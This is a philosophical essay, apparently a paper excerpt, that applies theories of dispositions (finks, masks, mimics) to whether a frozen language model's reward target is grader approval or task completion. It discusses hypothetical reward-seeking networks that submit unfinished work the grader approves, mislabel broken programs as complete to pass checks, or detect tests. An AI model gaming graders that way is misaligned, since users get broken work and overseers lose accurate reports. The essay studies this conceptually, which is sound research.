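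The designers' standard still leaves a few cases open. When a prompt yields "know" in one batch and "have" in another, both runs may follow the specification exactly, so neither is a malfunction. The network then has no single output for that prompt unless we also state the batch size. The standard also doesn't determine what the network is aiming at. Engineers specified the arithmetic, but training produced the weights, and no specification determines whether choosing 011 is a success at getting approval or a failure to finish the task. This is the error problem, which belongs to premise 3.

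Premise 1 therefore holds if it is worded more carefully. Fixed weights and a specified way of doing the arithmetic together determine the probability of every output on every input the network can receive. Determining a single output also requires a decoding rule. These details hardly matter when one option is far more probable than the rest, and the choice is then settled enough for the argument. But if two options are nearly tied, the batch size may affect which one is chosen, so a dispositionalist should not base a claim about the network's target on that output.

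## Can a network have a target that its behavior would not show?

Most philosophers who write about dispositions now think a thing can have a disposition that it wouldn't show, and can give the typical response without having the disposition. This matters for how we test a network's target. According to premise 3, having a target consists in how the network would act, so we could find out whether a network's target is approval by asking what it would choose if it could get approval or finish the task, but not both. That test assumes that having a disposition is just a matter of what a thing would do in the relevant situation, which most of these philosophers reject.

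### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

The assumption has a name, the simple conditional analysis, and Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it:

A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C happened.

For a fragile glass, C is a blow and M is breaking.

C. B. Martin's counterexample uses an electrical wire, which is "live" if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. Martin connects a dead wire to a device he calls an electro-fink, which detects contact with a conductor and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead on contact. Before contact, that wire is live, yet it would not conduct if touched. An object can therefore have a disposition without the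 matching "would" statement being true, and vice versa.

One objection is that nothing acts instantly, so some current would flow before the device responded. Lewis (1997) replies in *Finkish Dispositions* that many responses take time to complete. If the response is enough current for long enough to electrocute someone, the reversed device only has to cut off the current before then, as an ordinary circuit-breaker does.

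Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird describe a different kind of interference. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, although its structure is still just as brittle. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote. Similarly, arsenic remains poisonous even in someone who has taken the antidote. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) distinguishes antidotes from finks. A response normally depends on both a property of the thing, called its causal basis, and suitable surroundings. A fink removes the causal basis, while an antidote interferes with the surroundings.

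Lewis gives an opposite example, which he credits to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. Because of the Hater, the dish would end up broken if someone struck it, so it mimics fragility without being fragile.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis keeps the "would" statement but adds the causal basis to it. In a simplified form, his analysis is:

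A thing is disposed to behave in a certain way under a condition if and only if it has some intrinsic property such that, if the condition arose and the thing kept that property for long enough, the condition and the property would together cause it to behave that way.

His full version also requires B to be everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise, a glass with only half the structure needed to break would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

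The added clause deals with finks. In another of Lewis's examples, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass has B, its brittle structure, but would lose it if struck. Lewis therefore considers a case in which the glass is struck and keeps that structure. It breaks in that case, so it counts as fragile now. The analysis also correctly classes the dead wire on the electro-fink as not live, because B must be present before contact and the wire would acquire it only on contact.

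The clause doesn't help with the packed glass, because the glass would keep its brittle structure through the blow anyway and the packing would still prevent the break. It doesn't help with the dish either. The dish has a structure that produces the distinctive sound, keeps that structure when struck, and ends up broken partly because of that structure.

| Case | Does it have the disposition, on the usual view? | Simple analysis | Lewis's analysis |
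|---|---|---|---|
| Live wire on a reversed electro-fink | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dead wire on an electro-fink | No | Yes | No |
| Fragile glass in packing | Yes | No | No |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | No | Yes | Yes |

Lewis thinks the last two rows arise from careless descriptions of particular dispositions, so he doesn't count them as failures. A poison, properly described, kills if someone swallows it without the antidote. To be fragile is to be disposed to break by a certain direct process, so breaking by the Hater doesn't count. He allows that other dispositions have no such restriction. We call HIV lethal even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defenses against other infections.

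Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, reports that few philosophers have accepted this way of setting masks aside. In his own repair, he first replaces the requirement that the thing keep B with an independence requirement, under which the stimulus may affect B only in the course of producing the response. He then extends the idea to masks, where the stimulus sets off something else that blocks the response.

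### The defense of the simple analysis

Choi and Gundersen think the simple analysis never needed repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they dispute the usual verdicts. They argue that while the glass is in its packing, it is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Each claim matches a "would" statement. On Choi's view, the dish is disposed to break when struck as long as the Hater is within earshot.

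Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, takes a similar view of finks. He accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would prevent it from breaking. He thinks the mistake is translating an everyday word like "fragile" into the philosophers' formula. He points out that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, while an identical match in a vacuum is not.

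He does think ordinary chance refutes the simple analysis. Suppose a fragile glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck, but survives being struck. The glass was fragile all along, but it is false that it would break if struck. A network that samples its answers is often in the same position, so we have to read "would" as something like "would probably", or count the share of cases in which the network responds, as David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose.

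The disagreement over finks and masks depends largely on whether dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis argues that the sorcerer's glass is a duplicate of others from the same production line, and that duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. He also describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. We wouldn't say that Willie has a disposition that makes him dangerous, because the relevant disposition is his brother's. Choi's *Improving Bird's antidotes* (2003) accepts that Bird's cases would refute the simple analysis if dispositions were intrinsic. But intrinsicness also causes trouble for Lewis, because if he says that the packed glass is disposed to break only without its packing, he has to explain why an unpacked duplicate has a disposition that the packed one lacks.

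Choi and Gundersen also need to explain why we still call the packed glass fragile. Choi answers that "fragile" means disposed to break when struck in the absence of finks, masks and mimics. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that nobody can finish the list of things to exclude without including "whatever stops a fragile thing from breaking", which is circular. It similarly objects that Gundersen relies on standard conditions without saying what they are.

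Bird has another objection to excluding every antidote in advance. Someone takes dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and then dies of a cobra bite. The venom killed because it was poisonous. If "poisonous" meant "kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison", the fact that the venom was poisonous could not explain the death, because an antidote was present.

### A mask, a fink and a mimic for a network

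All three kinds of interference can arise when a network chooses between 100, a finished task that the grader rejects, and 011, an unfinished task that the grader approves.

A filter can mask a network's target. Suppose the target is approval, and the network gives 011 a probability of 0.9. Its developers add a filter that checks each submission and substitutes 100 for any unfinished task it detects. If the filter catches nine in ten, users receive 011 only 9% of the time. The filter has not changed the network, so its target is still approval. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, argues that a mask may only make a response less likely, as thin bubble wrap might make a glass less likely to break. He also distinguishes the glass, which has a masked disposition to break, from the larger object made up of the glass and its wrapping, which has no such disposition. In the same way, the network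 is disposed to produce 011, but the product that contains both the network and the filter is not disposed to deliver it.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation, is harder to classify. Suppose it includes an instruction never to submit unfinished work, and the network then chooses 100. The instruction is part of the network's input, so it changes the network's own output. Bird describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he bites his tongue, he is still irascible, and his self-control is an antidote. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he has lost the disposition, and the drug is a fink. A system prompt might work in either way, because the network would choose 100 whether it still had approval as its target but followed the instruction, or the instruction removed that target for the rest of the conversation.

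Another pair, 110 and 100, may distinguish these possibilities. The task is done in both, so the instruction doesn't favor either. A network that still targets approval will choose 110. One that now targets only finished tasks has no reason to prefer either, though it might happen to break ties in favor of approval.

**A fink.** Suppose a conversation opens with a statement that automated tests will score the work, and the network pursues approval. So far it has chosen only between 111 and 000. The next message offers 100 or 011, and its description of these options reveals that the tests pass unfinished work. The network decides that such tests are worthless and pursues finished tasks for the rest of the conversation. It therefore chooses 100, even though it was pursuing approval until the message arrived. Conversely, a network that cared only about the task might start pursuing approval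 because the question drew its attention to the grader, in which case the test would create the target it appeared to detect.

Experimenters already have to guard against effects like these. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained beliefs about the grader's preference into models instead of stating the preference in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognize a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. In one of their transcripts, a model called the stated grader preference a trap and sided with the company's leadership. Training the belief in avoids the suspicious prompt but changes the weights, so the network they test is not quite the one whose target was in question.

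However, a model can change its choice without changing its target. If it abandons the stated grader because it predicts that a hidden evaluator will reward it for doing so, its target has been approval throughout, and only its prediction about how to get approval has changed.

A network whose target is whatever the user wants could mimic an approval-seeking network. Suppose a student asks for help with an assignment, and the network infers that she only needs code that passes the course's automated tests. It would choose 011, as an approval-seeking network would. If the student added that she needed a working program, the mimic would switch to 100, but the approval-seeking network would stay with 011 because the grader's verdict would be the same.

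Højmark and colleagues found the opposite case, in which a model made the same choice a user-serving model would make, but because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with users. Their definition of reward-seeking is designed for such cases, since it depends on whether a model's behavior would change if its beliefs about the grader did. This test can still mislead if a new belief about the grader also changes what the model thinks users want.

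These mimics show that a network has approval as its target only if it chooses outcomes because the grader approves of them, rather than choosing outcomes that happen to be approved.

### What freezing rules out

Freezing the weights rules out one kind of fink. While a network is still training, a divergent episode could lead to an update that changes its target. The update usually comes after the choice, so the first such episode would still reveal the old target. But if the system updated its weights partway through an episode, the target could change before the network made its choice. No input can cause such an update once the weights are frozen.

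If the causal basis B of the target lies entirely in the weights, a frozen network keeps B through every possible prompt. It therefore always meets Lewis's condition that the thing keep B, and finks are no longer a problem for either analysis. Masks and mimics are still problems, because they don't depend on removing B.

But the context changes with every token. Lewis's point about timing applies here, since a model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it submits anything. If it writes early on that the tests are broken and only a working program matters, that sentence becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterward, so the pursuit of approval can begin and then stop partway.

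An agent with a stored memory provides a clearer case. Suppose its memory contains the note "passing the tests is what counts". With the note it pursues approval, and with the same weights but no note it pursues finished tasks. A divergent task causes it to delete the note before choosing, so it chooses 100. Deleting the note removes part of the causal basis of its earlier target, which was the weights and the note together. On Lewis's analysis, the agent was disposed to choose 011, because it would have done so if the note had stayed. But that disposition belonged to the agent with its memory. The note is not an intrinsic property of the weights, so the weights alone never had approval as their target.

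Barack and Jaegle (2022) similarly conclude in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence, which they define as a disposition to perform tasks, belongs to an agent and its context together. They compare it to a battery, a wire and a socket. The battery can supply current and the wire can carry it, but only all three together are disposed to light a bulb. Whether the same is true of a reward target depends on the network. If a network pursued approval in every context, it would not need any particular note or prompt, and by Barack and Jaegle's test its weights alone would have the target.

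A dispositionalist could avoid finks by attributing the target to the whole policy, which never changes, but then there may be no single target, as with Chalmers's threads. Considering one context at a time doesn't avoid finks, because describing the offered pair adds text to the context that can change what the network then pursues.

Lewis also describes a glass that loses one basis for its fragility when struck but gains another in time to break. A network could similarly switch its target from approval to the reward number when it reads the question. Both targets favor 011 over 100, so the network would still choose 011 as predicted, and that choice alone would not reveal the switch.

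### Reading a target off a list of outputs

A complete list of what a frozen network would do would give the probability of every output for every input. The quickest way to find the network's target would be to look up the entry for 100 against 011. Finks, mimics and a system prompt that works as a mask can make that entry misleading, even when we know it exactly. An external filter is easier to deal with, because the list can record what the network produces before the filter acts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a sample of a model's outputs does not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them.

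Other entries can correct many of these mistakes. We can compare conversations with and without the instruction, vary what the user seems to want, or see what the network chooses after the revealing question. But it is hard to decide which entries show the network undisturbed. Suppose it chooses 100 when the prompt says "ship only working code" and 011 when the prompt says "automated tests will score this". Its target might be approval, with the first prompt acting as a mask, or it might equally be finished tasks, with the second prompt acting as a fink. A glass has normal conditions, to which packing is an addition, but a language model always runs on some input, and its developers decide which input is usual. If we define the undisturbed entries as those where nothing suppresses the network's real target, we return to the circularity in Choi's defense.

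More entries might favor one of these readings, as the choice between 110 and 100 did for the system prompt. If they don't, we need to know what causes each choice. Lewis added such causes to the simple analysis, and a list of outputs leaves them out. Premise 3 should therefore be revised to say that having a target consists in how the network would act across many inputs and what would cause it to act that way.

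A network can therefore have a target that it wouldn't show in the episode meant to reveal it. Hiding a target on every input is much harder. A prompt can't do this, because the list also includes inputs without that prompt. Only something in the weights that is active on every input could keep the target hidden across the whole list.

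## Do blocking mechanisms inside the weights cancel the target?

Suppose a frozen network has two learned tendencies in its weights. One pushes it toward whatever the grader approves. The other stops it from choosing an unfinished task whenever a finished one is available. Given a choice between 100 (only the task is done) and 011 (approval and a high number, but no finished task), it chooses 100, and it always will because its weights never change. Its target might still be approval, with the second tendency blocking that choice, or the second tendency might mean that approval isn't its target.

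In the three-feature example, we can list this network's choices for all 28 pairs of outcomes. In 16 pairs, only one outcome has the task done, and the restraint makes the network choose it. In eight of the other 12, only one outcome has approval, and the network chooses that one. The last four pairs differ only in the reward number, and we can suppose that the network chooses the higher number. A network that ranks finished tasks first, approval second and the reward number third would make the same 28 choices.

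### Mistakes as interference

The same problem arises for people who make mistakes in arithmetic. Someone who means plus by "+" might add 189 and 277 and answer 456 instead of 466. If her dispositions are simply what she would do, she was disposed to say 456. The dispositional answer to Kripke then implies that she meant some strange function for which 456 is correct, and that nobody ever adds wrongly.

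C. B. Martin and John Heil try to avoid this result by suggesting that she was disposed to give the right sum all along, but a fink or a mask interfered. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, agree that this explains some mistakes. If a loud noise makes her forget to carry, she keeps her disposition to add and the noise masks it. If a huge sum confuses her so much that she starts following a different rule, the sum is a fink. On Martin and Heil's approach, the network's target would be approval and its learned restraint would be a mask.

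Another approach identifies what she means with what she would answer in ideal conditions. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, points out that this is circular if "ideal" just means the conditions in which she gives the right answer. Kripke thought a little experimentation would show that nobody can define ideal conditions in any other way. Guardo replies that this is not a proof, but he still rejects the approach because he thinks people lack the ideal-condition dispositions it requires. For our network, ideal conditions would be ones without its restraint, and if the restraint is always active, no input can create those conditions in a frozen network.

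### The enchanted glass

Handfield and Bird object that many mistakes have no outside cause. In their example, Saul adds 187 and 23 in silence, with pencils and paper, and still forgets to carry, so if something masked his disposition to add, it was part of Saul himself.

Handfield and Bird doubt that a thing can have both a disposition and a built-in mask or fink for it. Suppose that Lewis's sorcerer, instead of waiting for a blow, enchants the fragile glass in advance, giving it an intrinsic property that will make it lose its brittle structure when struck. They think it plausible that this added property already removes the glass's fragility, even though the structure is still there for now.

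Their example of a mask involves lactose intolerance. Joon's body does not make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so milk upsets his stomach. When he stirs lactase into his drink, he feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase. Nobody would say Jim is also lactose intolerant and his own enzyme hides it. Handfield and Bird conclude that a thing with an intrinsic fink or mask for a disposition doesn't have the disposition.

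Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, supports this with two tests from Choi. A thing passes the first if it would respond to the stimulus, and the second if an exact duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, could clearly have the disposition. A glass in packing fails the first test but passes the second, because a duplicate without packing would break. The enchanted glass fails both, because every duplicate has the same enchantment.

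We can easily make an exact duplicate of a network by copying its weights. If the restraint works on every input, every copy will choose 100 whatever prompt we give it. The network then fails both tests for a disposition to choose 011.

### Where does the network end?

Whether a restraint is intrinsic depends on which system we are describing. Handfield and Bird illustrate this with a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile if radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down. So are the uranium and the raised rods together, although the fail-safe would drop the rods before a meltdown could happen. But the uranium, the rods and the fail-safe together are not disposed to melt down, as long as the fail-safe works.

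We can draw similar boundaries around an AI product. Suppose its weights contain a tendency to seek approval, but a single restraint always prevents the product from delivering 011 when 100 is available. The restraint could be in the weights, the system prompt or an outside filter. The table shows how Handfield and Bird's reasoning applies to each case.

| Is this disposed to choose or deliver 011? | Restraint in the weights | Restraint in the system prompt | Restraint in an outside filter |
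|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| The weights and the system prompt | No | No | Yes |
| The whole product | No | No | No |

Users would get 100 in all three cases. But if someone copied the weights and ran them without the prompt or the filter, the copy would choose 100 in the first case and 011 in the other two. So "the model doesn't seek approval" could be true of the product and false of the weights. We are asking about the frozen network, so the first row is the relevant one.

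### Temporary and permanent masks

Michael Fara thinks some masks can be intrinsic. Suppose lemons give him a stomachache, but he has just drunk some milk, which will prevent it. He says he is still disposed to get a stomachache from lemons, even though the milk has changed his intrinsic properties. He concedes that an operation to improve his digestion would remove the disposition, because the operation's effect is relatively permanent.

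Handfield and Bird are not sure that the milk is intrinsic to Fara. A person can be inside an office without being an intrinsic feature of it, and undigested milk may be inside someone in the same way. But they are willing to narrow their claim to relatively permanent masks. Under the narrower claim, Saul might keep his disposition to add while drunk, but his inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in his head is permanent.

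Fara's distinction matters for a restraint that is in the weights but acts only when a system prompt activates it. The prompt produces a pattern of internal activity that lasts for one conversation, as the milk lasts for a few hours. Fara could say that the network still has approval as its target during that conversation. A restraint that is active on every input is more like the operation, because it can't wear off while the weights are frozen. Fara's view doesn't support the claim that a network with this kind of restraint still has the target that the restraint blocks.

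Choi doubts that duration is what matters. He imagines a brick that regularly changes from rectangular to round and back. While it is rectangular, it isn't disposed to roll, even though that shape is temporary. By the same reasoning, a network might lose its target during a brief restraint and regain it afterward.

### The case for intrinsic masks

Randolph Clarke argues that intrinsic finks and masks are possible. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, discusses two of his examples. In the first, a strong man acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man is still strong until he touches a heavy object. In the second, Clarke was playing American football as a child when he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He had the power to score, but his disposition to drop the ball when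 running masked that power.

Choi replies that this reasoning would give ordinary things absurd dispositions. Aluminum has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it forms a protective oxide skin when it meets oxygen. If the strong man is still strong, aluminum should be disposed to rust, with its oxide skin as the mask, and a healthy bird should be disposed to fall out of the sky, with its ability to fly as the mask. Clarke answers that not all cases need the same treatment, but Choi wants a principle that separates them.

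Kittle argues that a disposition isn't fully specified until we state the circumstances. A bird may be disposed to fall in a vacuum but not in ordinary air. He also argues that dispositions vary in how often a thing must respond to count as having them. If a bird must fly in 90% of cases to be disposed to fly, it can be disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling in 10% of them is enough. The football example has lower thresholds. A boy might be disposed to score if he succeeds in 30% of attempts, and disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20% of runs. He can easily have both dispositions, and one can sometimes mask the other.

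A learned restraint may also be partial. Turyn's *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2026) describes a glass in bubble wrap that chips instead of shattering when dropped. Suppose a restraint lowers a network's probability of choosing 011 from 0.9 to 0.3. On Kittle's account, the network could be disposed both to choose 011 and to choose 100, if the threshold for each is low enough. Handfield and Bird also find opposed dispositions much less implausible when both are probabilistic. But this approval-seeking isn't hidden, because it would show up in about three runs out of ten. If the restraint lowered the probability nearly to zero, Kittle's account would give no reason to say that the network still had the disposition.

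Clarke and Lauren Ashwell also argue from intrinsic masks that something outside can disable. Ashwell imagines a fruit containing a protein that acts on the tongue and stops the fruit from tasting sour. If a spray protected someone's tongue from the protein, the fruit would taste sour to them without having changed. If sourness is intrinsic to the fruit, the fruit must already have been sour before the spray, despite the mask inside it.

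For a network, a prompt could do what the spray does. Suppose the restraint fails when a prompt contains a certain nonsense string, and the network then chooses 011. The weights are the same with and without the string, so if their dispositions are intrinsic, they were disposed to seek approval all along. Kittle's point about circumstances suggests a more modest description, in which the weights were always disposed to choose 011 with the string and 100 without it. Both descriptions fit all the same outputs, but they differ over whether the responses to the string reveal the network's target. That depends on how much such an unusual input should count.

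If no input can disable the restraint, the fruit argument doesn't help. Handfield and Bird's conclusion then looks right for a frozen network, and the weights as a whole are not disposed to choose 011. But the general dispute about intrinsic masks is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bird himself among the later critics of the view that dispositions can't have intrinsic finks.

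### The privileging problem

Lewis was willing to say that a glass with an intrinsic fink is disposed both to break and not to break when struck. Handfield and Bird doubt that this is coherent, but they accept it for the sake of argument and ask what follows for Saul. Suppose he has a poor memory and answers 456 when asked for 189 + 277. He is then disposed to give both the right answer, 466, and the wrong one. If following a rule means having a disposition to conform to it, he is following both addition and some deviant rule. Martin and Heil can still say that he is disposed to add, but nothing makes that disposition, rather than the deviant one, determine what he means.

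Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. Even if the network has a blocked disposition to choose 011 as well as an active disposition to choose 100, we still need a reason to say that the blocked one determines its target. Calling it a capacity, the word Martin and Heil prefer, isn't enough. As Handfield and Bird note, someone can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke.

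One possible reason to privilege a disposition is that the system shows it when working normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal of this kind by Jared Warren, who excludes situations in which drink, exhaustion or mind-altering drugs interfere with a person's thinking. This doesn't help to uncover a hidden target in the network, because the network is working normally, restraint included, when it chooses 100.

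Lewis gives a different reason in his own answer to Kripke. He thinks addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it treats large numbers differently. It is unclear whether this reason favors "approval" as the network's target. It may count against "approval, except when the task is unfinished", but the network's choices also fit "finished tasks first, then approval", which has no exception and may be just as natural as "approval". Paul Boghossian also sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties and mathematical functions.

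### Looking for the target in a component

The privileging problem might be easier if the target and the restraint were in different parts of the network. Handfield and Bird consider a similar reply about a pocket calculator whose display and memory hold only ten digits. It can't add longer numbers, but we might say that only its display and memory are limited. We would extend its range by upgrading those parts and keeping the same processor. On this view, the processor does the adding, and the parts that limit it are outside it.

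Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a neural network do, could find a similar division. Suppose one component, A, estimates how much the grader would approve of each option and pushes the network toward the option with the highest estimate. Another component, B, blocks that push when it would leave the task unfinished. One could say that A contains the network's target and that B masks it from outside A, as packing around a glass masks the glass's fragility.

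Handfield and Bird give several reasons why this kind of reply is incomplete. One is that any part of Saul's brain will eventually decay, which is a permanent obstacle to its adding enormous numbers. This objection applies only to living things, and frozen weights don't decay in that way. Handfield and Bird's other objections are harder to answer in the network's case.

The calculator's processor needs memory to add long numbers, because at each step it adds only two single digits and perhaps a carried 1. Similarly, A only produces estimates. The same estimates could help another network avoid approval, or warn its developers that the grader was making mistakes. A contributes to the pursuit of approval only because other components turn its estimates into choices, and B helps determine those choices.

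The privileging problem then returns, because we need a reason to say that A alone determines the network's target, rather than A and B together. Handfield and Bird leave open that such a reason can be found. They expect that neuropsychologists may one day explain which parts of a brain matter, and they mention evolutionary history as a possible guide. For a network, the corresponding guide would be its training history.

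The way the rest of the network responds to B might also give us a reason to privilege A. Suppose the network writes software, and B blocks any submission that isn't labeled complete. If the network starts labeling broken programs as complete so that it can submit them, that would be a good reason to do so, because its planning serves approval and treats B as an obstacle. But this evidence comes from what the network does on other inputs, so the target isn't completely hidden. The three-feature example offers no such evidence, because it contains no labels to falsify and the two descriptions of our network agree on every pair.

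Someone who thinks targets are internal representations could avoid the dispute about masks. Choi imagines a triangle made of a substance that becomes rectangular as soon as anyone starts counting its corners. Until then, it is still a triangle. Handfield concludes that properties like shape, which are not dispositions, can coexist with an intrinsic fink. If having approval as a target is a matter of internal structure, that structure could likewise remain when B prevents it from affecting behavior. But the presence of A doesn't show that the network has this target, because a network can represent approval without pursuing it. A representationalist still has to say what role a representation must play to count as a goal, and whether A plays that role while B blocks it.

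### Does removing a restraint reveal an old target?

Researchers could try to find out by deleting B. If the network then chose 011 over 100, a natural interpretation would be that they had uncovered its real target. Ashwell supports this interpretation by arguing that if the network had no disposition to seek approval, B would have had nothing to prevent. Opponents can answer that B was preventing the network from acquiring the disposition. Defenders of intrinsic masks reply that deleting B only removes something, so it's hard to see where a new disposition could have come from.

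But deleting part of a network can do more than take something away. The components after B now receive different numbers, perhaps ones they never received in training, and their responses may result from the damage. Deletion can also create a new disposition. A mason could chisel a rectangular brick into a ball that rolls, but the brick wasn't disposed to roll before. Similarly, a large network may contain many smaller networks that someone could produce by deleting weights, and they needn't all pursue the same thing.

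In the three-feature example, one network ranks finished tasks first, approval second and the reward number third. Component B compares the options on whether the task is done, and if they tie, component A compares them on approval. If researchers delete B, A decides between 100 and 011, and the network chooses 011. Deleting B has removed the network's first priority and left its second, so this choice doesn't show that approval was its main target all along.

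That network and the one with the restraint could have exactly the same weights. In both, B determines the choice in the 16 pairs where only one option has the task done, A determines it in the eight others where only one has approval, and the reward number determines it in the last four. Deleting B would have the same effect under either description, so the experiment can't show which description is right, and there may be no further fact to discover. A dispositionalist can still give the network a definite target, the ranking that fits all 28 choices. Approval is part of that target but ranks below finishing the task.

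Deleting B gives better evidence that the target was already there if the intact network showed signs of it. If the network had been mislabeling broken programs to get them past B, and submitted them openly once B was gone, a target of approval would explain its behavior well both before and after the deletion.

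## Does the answer depend on which inputs are counted?

Besides the nonsense string that disables a restraint, "every possible input" includes pages of random characters, stories in which the network plays a villain, and prompts written to produce a particular answer. A user can write "whatever the options are, reply 011", and an obedient network will reply 011 whatever its target is. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many common designs, including GPT-style transformers, can produce any output when given the right input, for nearly all settings of their weights.

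No real language model, then, acts for the same target on every input. A network that chooses finished tasks in thousands of ordinary conversations will still choose something else in response to some string. If a single exception ruled out a target, no such network would have one. A dispositionalist therefore has to give some inputs more weight than others.

### The best fit under a weighting

An input distribution D gives each input x a share, D(x), and the shares add up to 1. For a candidate target c, let m(c, x) be the probability that the network, given x, picks the outcome that c ranks lower. If c ranks the two outcomes equally, m is zero, because either choice suits it. The expected mismatch between the candidate and the policy is

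M(c, D) = Σₓ D(x) · m(c, x)

and the best-fitting target under D is the candidate with the smallest M. Two people who agree about everything the network would do can still disagree about which candidate that is, if they use different distributions.

Suppose a frozen network in the three-feature example always picks the outcome with more features, and breaks ties in favor of a finished task (T). T conflicts with the grader's approval (G) on four of the 28 pairs:

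| Pair | Number of features | The network's choice | Candidate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 010 | 1 and 1 | 100 | T |
| 101 or 010 | 2 and 1 | 101 | T |
| 101 or 011 | 2 and 2 | 101 | T |
| 100 or 011 | 1 and 2 | 011 | G |

If the four pairs have equal shares, T has a mismatch of 0.25 and G has one of 0.75, so the network looks 75% task-seeking. If the last pair instead has 80% of the total and the other three divide the remaining 20%, the mismatches become 0.8 for T and 0.2 for G, and the same network looks 80% grader-seeking. The network looks more grader-seeking than task-seeking once the last pair's share exceeds one half.

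A third candidate, the number of features, has zero mismatch under every distribution over the 28 pairs. A researcher who compared only T with G would conclude that the network was a task-seeker or a grader-seeker, depending on the test set, and would miss that the number of features explains both results.

### Four ways to choose the distribution

The training distribution, an obvious choice, cannot distinguish between T, G, the reward number and the number of features in the three-feature example. It puts all its weight on 111 against 000, where all four have a mismatch of zero.

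Expected deployment is a more useful choice of D, especially to a developer who wants to know how a product will behave, but it makes a target partly extrinsic, because the target then depends on where the network is used as well as on its weights. Suppose two companies run identical copies of the feature-counting network. One has reliable tests, so its copy rarely has to choose between a working program that fails them and a broken one that passes. The other has faulty tests, so its copy faces this choice in most of its work. If T and G are the only candidates, the first copy is task-seeking and the second is grader-seeking. Repairing the faulty tests would change the second copy's target without changing its weights.

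A philosopher might prefer to count inputs from nearby possible situations, meaning those that could easily have arisen. This has the advantage of including cases that never happen, since a disposition can exist without ever showing itself. But which situations are nearby depends on where the network is, so the two copies could again have different targets.

Counting all inputs equally removes the influence of the network's surroundings. But nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, so the network's target would depend almost entirely on how it responds to them. Counting equally looks sensible in the three-feature example only because we left the gibberish out.

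### How many cases are enough?

The same difficulty arises for ordinary dispositions. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), propose this analysis:

A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if, in a suitable proportion of C-cases, it would M.

A C-case is one fully specific way for C to come about. For a falling glass, it includes the height of the drop and the hardness of the floor. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter explains the reason for counting cases instead of relying on one, using the example of a sturdy concrete block. If the block lands on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. That one case doesn't make the block fragile, just as a crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one exact kind of drop.

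By this reasoning, a prompt that makes a task-seeking network choose approval could be an Achilles' heel. The network would choose 011 in response to that prompt, but the prompt is only one case among many. Counting cases also allows dispositions to come in degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another by breaking in more cases.

The analysis leaves it to context what proportion of cases is suitable and how much each case counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a case's weight is also supposed to depend on how close the case is to actuality, and it is very hard to make sense of proportions with so many influences on them. The analysis also has to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases. That problem doesn't arise for a frozen network, which has finitely many inputs, but we still can't tell from a count how much each input matters.

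Vetter asks what a "suitable proportion" is suitable for. Manley and Wasserman's Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, but does so on only about a third of evenings. Vetter supposes that a typical fragile object breaks in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it. But if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation at all, the object may break in fewer than 1% of cases, because in most of them it is sitting safely in a cupboard. If a suitable proportion can be almost anything, the word "suitable" explains very little.

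Vetter suggests dropping the restriction to a particular stimulus and requiring only a uniformly low proportion of cases, so that "disposed to" means something close to "can". This standard would be too permissive for reward targets. The feature-counting network can choose a finished task over approval and can also do the reverse, so it would be disposed to pursue both.

The best-fit definition needs no threshold because it compares candidates with each other, but the best candidate may still fit badly. If T has a mismatch of 0.49 and G has one of 0.51, the definition selects T, even though T hardly describes the network's target.

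The standard for calling something "fragile" can depend on context without causing a problem. A museum and a moving company can use different standards for the same vase, and both can be right. Context dependence is more of a problem for dispositionalism about reward targets, which holds that the network already has its target before anyone asks. If the asker's purposes determine the input distribution D, there is a definite mismatch between the network and each candidate target under every distribution, but nothing about the network makes one distribution the right one.

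### Could a more natural target win?

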